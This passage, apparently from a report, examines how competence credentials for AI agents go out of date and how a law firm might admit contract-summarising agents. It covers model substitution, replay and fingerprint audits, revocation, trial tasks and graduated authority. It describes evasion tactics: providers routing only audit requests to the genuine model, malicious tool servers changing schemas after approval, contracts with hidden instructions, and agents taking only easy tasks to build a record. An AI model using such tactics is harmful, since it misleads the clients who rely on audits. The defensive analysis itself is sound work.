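Fixed budgets are the easiest measure to repeat if the issuer records them fully. Cole and colleagues found that a time limit can affect an agent's performance even if the agent never reaches it, so the credential should state the limit the agent was told. A limit in tokens is easier to reproduce than one in seconds, which depends on the speed of the server. Cole and colleagues also had every agent search the same saved copy of web pages from 1 October 2026. Another laboratory can use the same pages a year later, although a client's agent will search the live web.

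## How credentials go out of date, and how changes are caught

Even a careful laboratory can measure Agent B only as it was on the day of the test. Agent B's credential has a test date of 2 November 2026, and the law firm might rely on it four weeks later. By then the score could mislead the firm because Agent B or the firm's contracts have changed, or because so many agents now do well on the test that a high score means little.

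### Why an accurate score stops being useful

The provider may move Agent B to a newer model, rewrite its instructions or give it another tool. The model can also change without the provider doing anything, because some models are sold under a rolling name ending in "latest" that always points to the newest version. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) excluded such names from its study of 165 models because the model behind them isn't fixed. The provider may also serve a different model under an unchanged name, a practice called model substitution.

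New models appear often enough to give providers a regular reason to switch. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates that the leading model on its capabilities index has held first place for a median of about seven weeks. Few providers will switch every time the lead changes, so this figure is only a rough guide to how often agents change.

A change in the work is harder for an issuer to notice. If the law firm takes on clients whose contracts mostly have mutual clauses, which Agent B handles less well, the firm should expect more mistakes, even though every hash and signature check still passes. Only the firm sees its contracts, so it has to recount the clause types from time to time.

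A test can also lose its value while the agent and the work stay the same. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had corrected the set between the two results, so the scores are for slightly different problems.

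On a saturated test, luck decides much of the ranking. Suppose one agent is right on 98 percent of clauses and another on 99.5 percent. The weaker agent makes four times as many mistakes, but on a test of 200 clauses it would score at least as high as the other about one time in eight. A law firm that only needs a minimum standard can accept this. An issuer that wants to rank agents has to write harder clauses and give the test a new version number, because scores on the two versions aren't comparable. It can test a few agents on both versions to show how the scores relate.

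### How long a credential should last

Suppose Agent B's provider replaces the model every 90 days on average, at random times, and tells nobody. The chance that it has replaced the model within t days of the test is 1 − e^(−t/90). If a credential lasts 30 days, that chance is 28 percent on the last day. For a client that arrives on a random day within the 30, the risk is about 15 percent. To keep the risk on the last day to 10 percent, the credential has to expire after about nine days.

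If Agent B's model lasted only as long as a typical leader on Epoch AI's index, a median of seven weeks, the risk on day 30 would be 35 percent. Announced updates are much easier to handle. If the provider releases a new version every 90 days on a known date, the laboratory can test each version as soon as it comes out and make the credential valid until the next release.

Short validity periods require many hours of work when people do the grading. Nine-day credentials need about 40 tests a year, compared with 12 for monthly ones. If each of the two lawyers spends five minutes per summary, a test on 200 clauses takes 33 hours of their combined time, and 40 tests take more than 1,300 hours. The laboratory can avoid most of this work by separating testing from signing. It signs a fresh nine-day credential whenever it can confirm that the configuration hasn't changed, and retests Agent B only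 when it has. To do this, the laboratory needs a reliable way to detect changes.

### Tying a credential to the agent's tools

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that stops working when an agent's tools change. In one of the paper's examples, an agent certified to write and test code picks up a web browser from a plug-in marketplace, and under existing systems its certificate remains valid. Zhou's remedy has four steps:

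1. The issuer lists each of the agent's tools with its name, version, permissions and a hash of its code. It puts the list in a fixed order and hashes the whole list.
2. It signs a certificate that contains this hash and the name and version of the model.
3. Whenever the agent asks for access to something, the verifier hashes the agent's current list of tools and compares the result with the certificate.
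4. If the two differ, the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools.

The agent's conversations and its users' preferences don't affect the hash, so the certificate stays valid during ordinary work. However, the certificate has no field for the agent's own instructions, so a provider could rewrite them without voiding it.

Zhou's certificate covers permission and contains no test score, but an issuer could put the same hash in a competence credential. Agent B's credential would then lapse as soon as the agent gained internet access, which the laboratory's test did not allow.

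Zhou tested the scheme on a five-agent research assistant that used Anthropic's Claude models. The checks and record-keeping added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute. They raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs and caught all seven attacks that Zhou staged, while an ordinary log-in system and activity logs caught none. Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence, so the result mainly confirms that the checks work as intended.

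The hash offers the least protection for closed tools, because the issuer can't see their code and has to hash the public description (the tool's name, version and input format) instead. If Agent B looks up legal terms in a commercial database, the database's owner could rebuild it without changing the hash. The model can also change undetected, since the certificate identifies it only by provider, name and version. The verifier also needs a truthful list of tools, and a dishonest provider that runs Agent B on its own servers could keep sending the old list.

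### Replaying past work

Zhou adds replay checks to catch hidden changes. Whoever sends Agent B a clause signs a hash of it, so Agent B can't later claim it received a different one. An auditor then runs the declared model on the same clause with the same settings and compares the new summary with the recorded one character by character.

If the auditor picks n past jobs at random and all of them pass, the auditor can be 99 percent confident that the share of all jobs that would fail is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n). That limit is about 9 percent for 50 jobs and 2.3 percent for 200. In an experiment on three small open models, replay detected about 99 percent of versions with hidden backdoors after ten comparisons. On average, the altered models' answers matched the original models' answers in 5.7 percent of characters.

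The method works well only if the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Zhou ran nine models from seven providers at their lowest randomness setting. Repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7 percent of characters, but those from Kimi K2.5 matched in 16.9 percent. Answers from different providers' models matched in 11.4 percent.

For agents that write prose, Zhou sets the pass mark at 10 percent. The 11.4 percent is slightly above that mark, although the paper describes it as well below, so a summary from the wrong model could often pass. Raising the mark causes false alarms. Even with the best measure and threshold Zhou found for the nine models, the rates of false alarms and misses in a single comparison add up to 41 percent. An honest agent that failed one comparison in five would have almost no chance of passing 50 in a row. Replay therefore suits agents that write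 code or fill in fixed fields better than it suits Agent B.

### Tools that change after a client has approved them

A client has a similar problem with tools on other companies' servers. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes an addition to MCP from Enclawed, Metere's employer. A tool server publishes a signed statement of how sensitive the data it handles may be. The client checks the signature against its own list of trusted signers, then lets its agent call only the tools on a fixed list. For example, an Enclawed agent that uses Google's Gmail server can search messages and write drafts, but a request to delete everything fails before it reaches Google.

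The fixed list stops a server from adding a dangerous new tool. Metere treats changes to an approved tool as a separate problem, called schema drift. A malicious server first shows a harmless description of a tool, then changes the tool's required inputs before the agent calls it. In tests that Metere cites, language models with permissive instructions completely failed to detect this. A client can catch a changed description by hashing it on approval and checking the hash before every call, but this won't catch a server that changes only the tool's behaviour.

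Enclawed's client rejects a statement if the signer's key has expired. Metere leaves freshness and revocation for individual statements to future work, so the client can still accept a server's statement after the facts it describes have changed.

### Expiry, revocation and freshness

An expiry date is the simplest protection. The issuer signs it with the rest of the credential, and a client can check it without contacting anyone. But the issuer can't change the date once the provider has the credential. If the laboratory discovers on the third day that its reference answers were wrong, a 30-day credential will remain valid for another 27 days.

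To revoke credentials, the laboratory gives each one a number and publishes a signed, dated list of the numbers it has withdrawn. The planning agent downloads the list, checks the signature and the date, and looks for Agent B's number. The list can also be out of date. If the laboratory publishes it once a day and the planning agent keeps each copy for a day, the agent could accept a credential for almost two days after it was withdrawn.

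The planning agent could instead ask the laboratory about Agent B each time it has work to assign. The answer is always current, but the laboratory learns which firms use which agents. An attacker could also hide a revocation by blocking the connection, unless the planning agent stops when it gets no answer.

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) set rules for when a recent copy of a record's status is enough and when a live check is necessary, as part of a payment protocol from their company, ChainIT. The answer depends on which of three risk tiers the organisation has assigned the payment to. Freshness is judged when somebody relies on the record, rather than when the parties first dealt with each other. The possible outcomes include approval, rejection and "Stale/Unknown", and the organisation decides in advance how to handle the last of these.

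The protocol covers authority to make payments, but the law firm could apply the same rules to competence. It might accept a day-old list for a routine supply contract and require a live check for the purchase of a company. If the laboratory doesn't respond to the live check, a lawyer could summarise the clauses instead.

A revocation notice should also state when the credential became wrong. If Agent B's model changed on 10 November and the laboratory finds out on 24 November, the firm has two weeks of summaries to check again. But revocation depends on somebody noticing the change, and a provider that has quietly moved to a cheaper model has no reason to report it.

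### How common model substitution is

Substitution can save a provider a lot of money. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists published prices for 16 models in September 2026. A million output tokens cost $20 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 cents with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether "shadow APIs" supply the models they advertise. These services resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. The researchers identified 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in 187 research papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity check, and another three differed substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of the medical questions in MedQA correctly through Google's own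 service, but only about 37 percent through the resellers.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed identity check is evidence of model substitution but doesn't prove it, and that a service that passes once may fail later. Shadow APIs operate outside the official sales channels, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate for ordinary providers. But Agent B's provider might buy from one, and might not know which model it gets.

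The problem extends beyond shadow APIs. Bruckner cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that were statistically incompatible with the original model. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the answers differed more than answers from two different models typically do.

### What a client can learn from the answers

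*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to detect from outside whether a provider has substituted another model for the one it claims to run. The substitute might be a smaller model, a model from another family, or a quantised (compressed) version of the claimed model, which is cheaper to run. Quantised versions are especially hard to detect.

| Method | What Cai and colleagues found | How it fails |
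|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | It usually names its family and developer, but answers about its size or quantisation were right less than 5 percent of the time | An instruction can make it give another name |
| Train a classifier on its writing | Between 49 and 52 percent accuracy in telling quantised versions from originals, where guessing gives 50 | Quantised versions write like the originals |
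| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, and its quantised version 77.8 | The provider can recognise the questions and send them to the right model |
| Compare the spread of answers to the same prompts | No better than chance when the provider substituted a quantised model for 20 percent of requests | Different server software can cause false alarms |
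| Compare the probabilities the model gives each token | The strongest of the software methods, sensitive even to quantisation | The client needs its own copy of the model, and the provider has to reveal the probabilities |

The failures with quantised models matter less for competence than for honest billing. If the quantised model is nearly as accurate as the original, the law firm overpays but still gets good summaries. But quantisation can also reduce accuracy considerably. Quantising the smaller Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems from 20.4 to 15.2 percent.

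Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments (TEEs) the most robust solution, but the provider has to agree to use one. In their test on one GPU with 64 simultaneous requests, a TEE reduced output by only about 3 percent.

### Detecting a substitute from a few short answers

Two methods from 2026 need much less text. They rely on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a model gives some numbers far more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. A client can therefore ask the same question many times and compare the distribution of answers with that of the official model.

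Bruckner used ten such tasks, including naming a random city and tossing a coin, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The whole study took about 326,000 requests and cost $34. With all 40 combinations of task and language, the equal error rate was 7.3 percent, meaning the test wrongly flagged 7.3 percent of honest services and missed the same share of substitutes. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6 percent.

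Even a false-positive rate of 7.3 percent is too high for automatic revocation, because if one service in 20 uses a substitute, about 60 percent of the services that fail the test will be honest. The test can still help an auditor decide which agents to examine more closely.

Miao and colleagues use five questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers such as letters, numbers or colours:

1. The auditor asks the official model each question 1,000 times and stores the counts. This costs between 6 and 96 cents and has to happen only once per model.
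2. It asks the service under suspicion each question 50 times, or 250 requests in all.
3. For each question, it calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both services ran the same model.
4. It combines the five results in a way that lets one very unlikely difference outweigh four ordinary ones.
5. It flags the service if the combined probability is 5 percent or less.

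If the official model picks the letter C 70 percent of the time, the auditor would expect C about 35 times in 50 answers. If the suspect service picks it only 20 times, the count is more than four standard deviations below that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

One audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, depending on the model. The audit made the correct decision more than 99.5 percent of the time for the four models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely. That average covers 15 substitutes for every honest service, so it mostly measures how well the test catches substitutes. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest services would still score 99.7 percent.

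Small changes in settings can make audits raise many more false alarms. Miao and colleagues kept the right model but changed its instructions or settings in 26 ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 percent of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral instruction, while DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1 percent after moderate changes, such as a request for lower-case answers.

An auditor can't simply compare Agent B with the official version of its model, because Agent B's own instructions and tools will alter the answers even if the provider is honest. It would be better for the laboratory to question the complete agent on the day of the test and store the counts with the test record. Later audits would compare Agent B's new counts with the stored ones. Sensitivity to changed instructions is an advantage here, because the credential applies only to the configuration the laboratory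 tested.

A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. Miao and colleagues use the mixture of answers to estimate what share of requests went to that model. In simulations that combined stored answers in an even split, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and under 2 points with 2,500. They haven't yet tried the method on a live service that mixes models.

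The provider could also recognise an audit and send only the audit's requests to the right model. Bruckner's solution is to reword the questions for each audit so that they look like everyday requests. That may work for a general chatbot, but a request for a random colour would stand out among those sent to an agent that summarises contracts. The law firm could instead send a few real clauses repeatedly and ask which party gives the indemnity. These requests would blend in with ordinary work, but the answers would probably vary less between models, so the firm would need more of them.

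### Monitoring the results

Checking finished work can reveal a fall in quality whatever caused it. Suppose Agent B has been right 90 percent of the time and the law firm wants to know if it falls to 80 percent. The firm accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing the fall. The standard formula for the number of tasks is:

n = (1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842√(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)²

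This gives about 69 tasks. The firm has to set its limit at a whole number of mistakes. If it raises the alarm at 12 or more mistakes in 69 summaries, it has a 4 percent chance of flagging an unchanged agent and a 75 percent chance of flagging one that has fallen to 80 percent. Detecting a fall to 85 percent just as reliably takes about 250 tasks.

False alarms add up when the firm repeats the check. After 12 monthly rounds, an unchanged agent has a 39 percent chance of having set off at least one false alarm. The firm should therefore investigate an alarm before anyone revokes a credential. It can first see whether its mix of clauses has changed, then compare Agent B's short answers with the stored counts, and send the laboratory whatever it finds.

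Monitoring is also slow for a small client. If the firm needs 30 summaries a week and a lawyer checks one in ten, it takes 23 weeks to collect 69 checked summaries, far longer than a 30-day credential lasts. Twenty such firms could collect them in about eight days by sharing their results, but they would have to agree on what counts as a correct summary and find a way to share results without revealing their clients' contracts.

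### Which changes should void a credential

The strictest rule is to void the credential after any change to the configuration. Signing new certificates would take little computing time. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates needs about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than a tenth of a millisecond. That estimate excludes new tests of competence. If the laboratory tested Agent B on 200 clauses after each week's updates, each lawyer would have to grade 10,400 summaries a year. Providers would also have a reason to delay security fixes to avoid paying for another test.

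The alternative is to tolerate small updates. Zhou's certificates can accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. However, the size of an update doesn't reliably predict its effect. GPT-6 Astra, for example, gained 37 points from a different harness. Small losses can also add up. Ten updates that each lower Agent B's reliability by one point would take it from 90 to 80 percent, though none would look serious alone. The laboratory should therefore compare each new version with the last one it tested in full, rather than with the version just before it.

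A reasonable compromise is to match the test to the change:

- **New credential without a test:** changes that can't affect the summaries, such as a different format for activity logs.
- **Short test on 69 new clauses:** a new version of an existing tool, or a small correction to the instructions. The laboratory suspends the credential until the agent passes.
- **Full test on 200 new clauses:** a new model, an additional tool or rewritten instructions.

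With four full tests a year and short ones in the other 48 weeks, each lawyer would grade about 4,100 summaries instead of 10,400. The short test would miss a fall to 80 percent a quarter of the time and a fall to 85 percent about two-thirds of the time. A client with a lot at stake might therefore insist on a full test after every update. If the provider releases one update a quarter, full testing is the better choice for everyone, because it takes only four tests a year.

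## Deciding whether to admit an agent

The planning agent still has three candidates for its indemnification clauses. Agent B has the credential described earlier, with 182 correct summaries out of 200. Suppose Agent A has a similar score from a laboratory that passes almost every agent, and Agent C is new and has no credential. The law firm can put all three through the same procedure, running the automatic checks first so that lawyers spend time only on the candidates that pass.

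### The checks in order

| Check | What a failure looks like | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | It doesn't match the text | Reject the agent and tell the issuer |
| Issuer | The firm doesn't know it or doesn't trust it | Ignore the credential and go on to trial tasks |
| Current status | The credential has expired, or the issuer has revoked it | Ask for a new one, and ask the issuer why it revoked the old one |
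| Current status | The issuer doesn't respond | Use a recent revocation list for routine work, and wait for an answer before important work |
| Agent's key | The agent can't sign a fresh random number with the key named in the credential | Reject the agent, because the credential belongs to another one |
| Configuration | The model version or a hash differs from the one tested | Treat the score as out of date and ask for a new test |
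| Task | The firm's clauses are longer than the tested ones, or of a different mix | Recalculate the score for the firm's mix, and give untested kinds to a lawyer |
| Trial tasks | Two or more wrong summaries out of ten | Reject the agent, or allow one longer trial on new clauses |
| First real work | Lawyers find more mistakes than the evidence suggested | Reduce the agent's authority and tell the issuer |

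Most of these failures don't prove dishonesty. If a credential has expired or its issuer is unknown, the firm is in the same position as if the agent had presented no credential.

The configuration check is the weakest automatic check, because a provider could switch models and still report the old hashes. The firm therefore also needs the tests for model substitution described in the previous section.

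If the task doesn't match, the firm may be able to change the request. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) recommend dividing a task until somebody can verify the result of each piece. The planning agent could ask for the parties, the covered losses and the maximum amount in separate fields, which are easier to check than a paragraph. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that an A2A request state the evidence the client will require, so that an agent that can't supply it can decline before starting.

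For the trial, the firm can take ten clauses that its lawyers summarised in earlier contracts and change the names and amounts. If four-fifths of its current clauses are mutual, eight of the ten should be too. The requests should look like ordinary work, and the firm shouldn't send the same clauses to that provider again. The planning agent can stop the trial at the second mistake. An agent that is right 60 percent of the time would reach that point after about five clauses on average.

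### How much the evidence is worth

Suppose 30 percent of the agents that advertise this skill are capable, so they get a clause right 90 percent of the time, and the rest are weak, so they get one right 60 percent of the time. An agent passes the trial if it gets at least nine of the ten clauses right. A capable agent passes 73.6 percent of the time and a weak one 4.6 percent of the time.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 221 of the 300 capable agents and 32 of the 700 weak ones would pass. An agent that passes therefore has an 87 percent chance of being capable.

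Suppose that 90 percent of capable agents and 20 percent of weak ones hold a credential from Agent B's laboratory. Then 270 capable agents and 140 weak ones hold it, so the credential alone raises the chance that Agent B is capable from 30 to 66 percent. If all the holders then take the trial, about 199 capable agents and six or seven weak ones pass. Agent B has the credential and passed the trial, so its chance of being capable is 97 percent.

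Agent A's laboratory gives credentials to 90 percent of capable agents but also to 80 percent of weak ones, so its credential raises the chance that A is capable only from 30 to 33 percent.

| Evidence | Chance of being capable, Agent B's laboratory | Chance of being capable, Agent A's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Credential only | 66% | 33% |
| Trial only, credential unknown | 87% | 87% |
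| Credential and trial | 97% | 88% |

A credential's strength as evidence is the share of capable agents that hold it divided by the share of weak agents that do. This ratio is 4.5 for the credential from Agent B's laboratory (90 ÷ 20) and 1.1 for the one from Agent A's (90 ÷ 80). The trial has a ratio of 15.9. To combine the credential and the trial, the client multiplies the starting odds that the agent is capable by both ratios. For Agent B, 3/7 × 4.5 × 15.9 gives odds of about 31 to 1, or a 97 percent probability that it is capable. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. By Edelman's figures, the TRUSTe website seal had a ratio of less than a half.

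The client has to estimate this ratio from the issuer's record of failed applicants, or from how well the issuer's earlier scores predicted real work, because the score on a credential isn't enough to work it out.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the credential and the trial are independent, so a weak agent with a credential is no more likely to pass the trial than one without. This is the assumption most likely to fail. An agent that is right 60 percent of the time has almost no chance of getting even 170 of 200 new clauses right. If a fifth of weak agents hold the credential anyway, the cause must be something other than luck, such as leaked clauses, a loose definition of a correct summary or a later switch to a cheaper model.

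Some of those causes would also help a weak agent in the trial. If the weak holders had memorised a published collection of clauses, and the firm took its ten trial clauses from the same collection, the weak holders might pass as often as capable agents do. The trial would then leave the chance at 66 percent instead of raising it to 97. The firm can reduce this risk by using its own unpublished contracts and having its own lawyers decide what counts as correct.

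The starting figure of 30 percent is also a guess. If only 5 percent of candidates were capable, an agent that passed the trial would still have only a 46 percent chance of being capable. Similarly, *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, found that checking with language models is useful mainly where bad citations are common or where people later filter out the false alarms.

Real agents also come in more than two kinds. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time would pass the trial 38 percent of the time, so ten clauses can't reliably separate good agents from fairly good ones.

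Finally, each agent gets one attempt. A weak agent that enters under ten names has a 38 percent chance of passing at least once. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, therefore lists uniqueness as one of the things that admission to an open network must establish. The firm could allow each company one application and check the company's legal identity.

### When a trial or a full check is cheaper

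Suppose a lawyer costs the firm $200 an hour and takes 15 minutes to summarise a clause, or five minutes to grade a trial summary against the old answer. If an agent charges $10 per summary, a trial costs at most $270. The laboratory's test on 200 clauses took 33 hours of lawyers' time, or about $6,700. Running its own trial is cheaper for a client than paying for the whole test, but if more than 25 clients share the cost of the test, each pays less than it would for a trial. This is Mittal's main argument for issuers.

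A good credential also reduces the number of trials. If the firm tests candidates at random, one in four passes, so it needs about four trials to find an agent it can admit. Among agents with a credential from Agent B's laboratory, half pass, so it needs about two. A credential from Agent A's laboratory barely reduces the number, because only 27 percent of its holders pass.

For a small job, even one trial may cost too much. Each summary by an agent saves the firm $40 of a lawyer's time, so the firm needs seven summaries to recover the cost of one trial. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "complexity floor" for the limit below which a client should skip elaborate delegation procedures, because they can cost more than the task is worth.

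Some clients don't need credentials because they check every result. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who delegates a task, checks the result and redoes whatever is wrong. With the firm's figures, the client would pay the agent's fee, the cost of the check, and $50 for each summary that a lawyer has to rewrite. If a check cost almost nothing, as when a program tests code, a capable agent would cost $15 per task and a weak one $30. Both are cheaper than a lawyer, so the client could hire either without a credential.

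An indemnification summary takes longer to check. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to compare a summary with a new clause, each check costs $33. That brings the total to $48 with a capable agent and $63 with a weak one, compared with $50 if the lawyer writes the summary. Checking everything would use up nearly all the savings, so the firm needs to know in advance which agent is capable. Automated checks can also be expensive. *Sherlock* (2025) found that having language models check a single output could multiply the cost by up to 53.2 and the delay by up to 28.9.

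*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives the rule that a further check pays only if it prevents more loss than it costs. A capable agent gets one summary in ten wrong, and rewriting a wrong one costs $50. Checking every summary at $33 each therefore pays only if a missed mistake would cost the firm more than about $380. The check can't prevent mistakes the planning agent makes later when copying a correct summary into the review.

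The firm should fix these rules itself, because many language models judge the value of a test badly. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios with stated costs and probabilities. In 32 of them, a model could pay to test one of two partners but would do better not to. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by 0.046. Of the 108 needless tests the models bought, 61 would not have helped even if they were free. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, making the best choice at every stage in 314 of the 324 scenarios. However, a real client would also have to estimate the costs and probabilities.

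### Rejection, limited work or full work

The decision depends on the job as well as the agent. Suppose a wrong summary of a routine supply contract costs the firm $200 to fix. Since an agent saves $40 per summary, unchecked work pays if fewer than 20 percent of the summaries are wrong. Once Agent B has a credential and has passed a trial, its expected error rate is 11 percent, so the firm can give it full work on these contracts. An agent with only the credential has an expected error rate slightly above 20 percent, so it should get limited work until it passes a trial.

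In the purchase of a company, a wrong summary might cost $5,000. Unchecked work would then pay only if fewer than 1 percent of the summaries were wrong, and none of the evidence about Agent B supports an error rate that low. The firm could still use Agent B's drafts if a lawyer checked each one.

Tomašev and colleagues make the same distinction between reputation, which is an agent's public record, and trust, which is a private threshold that each client sets for each kind of job. An agent with an excellent record can still fall short of a client's threshold for high-stakes work. They propose graduated authority, in which agents that have earned little trust face spending limits and mandatory supervision, while agents with a strong record work with little intervention.

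*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) divides such authority into four levels. In the law firm they would work like this:

1. **Shadow:** Agent B drafts summaries, but nobody uses them in a review.
2. **Assist:** A lawyer approves each summary before it goes into the review.
3. **Autonomous-sampled:** The planning agent uses the summaries directly, and a lawyer checks some of them.
4. **Full:** The agent works freely, and the firm audits the results afterwards.

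The levels apply to individual skills, so Agent B could have full authority over one-way clauses while a lawyer still approved its work on mutual ones. This limits a form of cheating that Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which an agent builds a good record by accepting only easy tasks.

Several frameworks make authority harder to gain than to lose. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), promotion requires both evidence of competence and a person's approval, but demotion is automatic when quality falls. *Soei* (2026) would grant coding agents autonomy for a class of tasks based on known-answer tests, and withdraw it if a model upgrade made the results worse. *HAIF* (2026) recommends at least three, five and eight work cycles before successive promotions, and immediate demotion after a critical error. However, a cycle can contain few checked results. A weak agent gets three out of three summaries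 right 22 percent of the time, so the law firm should count checked summaries instead of cycles.

An agent's permissions should also match its level. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work if they hold a suitable certification or their reputation is above a set threshold. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only when needed and only for that task, with a person's approval where appropriate. Even a competent agent needs such limits, because hidden instructions in a contract could trick it into misusing valid permissions. Agent B needs only one clause and its definitions, so it shouldn't have access to the whole client file. If Agent B's reputation dropped suddenly, the system would cancel its access and any access it had passed on to other agents.

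Some actions need a person's approval even when an agent has good results. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends explicit approval before an agent commits to anything irreversible or of high value. Limits also have to cover the whole job. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates to two others, each also allowed to buy one. Together, those two can buy two items without either exceeding its own limit. So if the firm allows 20 unchecked summaries per contract, the planning agent has to deduct each one from a shared total before assigning it.

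*Intelligent AI Delegation* reports no measurements. Graduated authority can only be as reliable as the record it is based on, and providers can easily fake public ratings, so the firm should promote agents mainly on results that its own lawyers have checked.

### Open bidding or a central registry

Tomašev and colleagues also favour decentralised market hubs for finding agents. A client advertises a task, agents submit bids, and the client checks the bidders' certificates before choosing one. They doubt that central registries listing every agent's skills, past work and availability can scale, and they argue that central coordination creates a single point of failure and can become a bottleneck.

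*Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central auction platform for agents, modelled on online advertising exchanges, which collect bids and sell a space on a web page within 100 milliseconds. Judging a legal agent is harder than comparing prices, but the platform would also track each agent's success rate and response times as they changed. A central platform can combine results from many clients, which a single law firm can't do. However, clients then depend on its operator's honesty.

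Agents still need a credential under open bidding. The sample bid in *Intelligent AI Delegation* includes a price of $5, a completion time, a privacy guarantee and a bond of 50 cents, but no success rate. In the earlier pricing example, a weak agent gained $4 per summary by pretending to be a reliable one, so a 50-cent bond would not deter it. The firm would have to run the same checks on every serious bidder.

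### Good agents that the procedure turns away

The ten-clause trial rejects 79 of the 300 capable agents in the example. If the firm also requires a credential from Agent B's laboratory, it rejects 101 of them. The added requirement keeps out about 26 more weak agents but also 22 more capable ones.

A longer trial is fairer to agents without credentials. If the firm sends 20 clauses and requires 17 correct answers, 260 of the 300 capable agents pass, but only 11 of the 700 weak ones do. An agent that passes has a 96 percent chance of being capable, nearly as high as for an agent that has a credential and passes the short trial. The firm could offer Agent C this longer trial, which would cost at most about $530. If Agent C had to pay for the lawyers' time, though, it would still face the same kind of barrier.

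The firm should also treat a missing credential as weaker evidence against a newcomer than against an established agent. If 90 percent of capable established agents hold one and only 20 percent of weak ones do, not having it lowers an established agent's chance of being capable from 30 to 5 percent. But few newcomers have had time to get tested. If 20 percent of capable newcomers and 5 percent of weak ones hold the credential, not having it lowers Agent C's chance only from 30 to 27 percent.

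Small providers have a more lasting problem, because they spread the cost of testing over fewer sales. A $6,700 test adds 67 cents to the cost of each summary for a provider that sells 10,000 before the next test. For one that sells 300, it adds $22, more than twice the price of the summary. Tomašev and colleagues worry that expensive assurance could similarly make safety a luxury good for clients, and they propose a minimum level of reliability for everyone.

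Newcomers also need work to build a record, and that work could be harder to find in markets run by language models. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that trade was much more concentrated on a few sellers in simulated markets of language-model agents than in comparable markets with human participants. In *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system based on payments, a new provider has no rating until at least one client with a similar payment history has hired it.

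To give newcomers a chance, the ranking method in *Internet 3.0* (2025) guarantees every agent a score above zero and can start newcomers with outside certification at a higher score. An agent with a score barely above zero may still never get a client. In a simulation in *Holos* (2026), a strong and a weak agent joined a market halfway through. The strong one soon received more work than its established competitors, while the weak one received little. That result depends on the market being able to measure performance, which is difficult when mistakes look like good work.

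A client can also reserve some work for agents it knows little about, but language models don't reliably do this on their own. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had models delegate 50 arithmetic questions to two agents, one that answered correctly 60 percent of the time and one that did so 50 percent of the time. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model often settled on one agent within a few rounds, sometimes the worse one.

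A standard remedy, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each agent's success rate that shrinks as the agent gets more work. The bonus is √(2 ln N ÷ n), where N is the total number of tasks and n is the number given to that agent. If an established agent has 81 correct summaries out of 90 and Agent C has 8 out of 10, the established agent scores 1.22 and Agent C scores 1.76, so Agent C gets the next clause.

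Choi and colleagues tested this rule with the Qwen model and two agents that were right 60 and 40 percent of the time. Without the rule, the model ended up favouring the worse agent in half of the runs. With the formula in its instructions, the model did so in 23 percent of runs, and it never did so when a separate program calculated the scores. The law firm could use such a program on routine contracts and have a lawyer check every summary by Agent C until that agent has a longer record.

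## From competent members to a working group

The admission procedure assesses one agent at a time, but a contract review can depend on several. In an example from Mittal, one agent extracts a contract's obligations, another summarises the clauses and a third resolves the cross-references. Even if all three held accurate credentials, the law firm wouldn't know how often the finished review is right.

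### Errors along a chain

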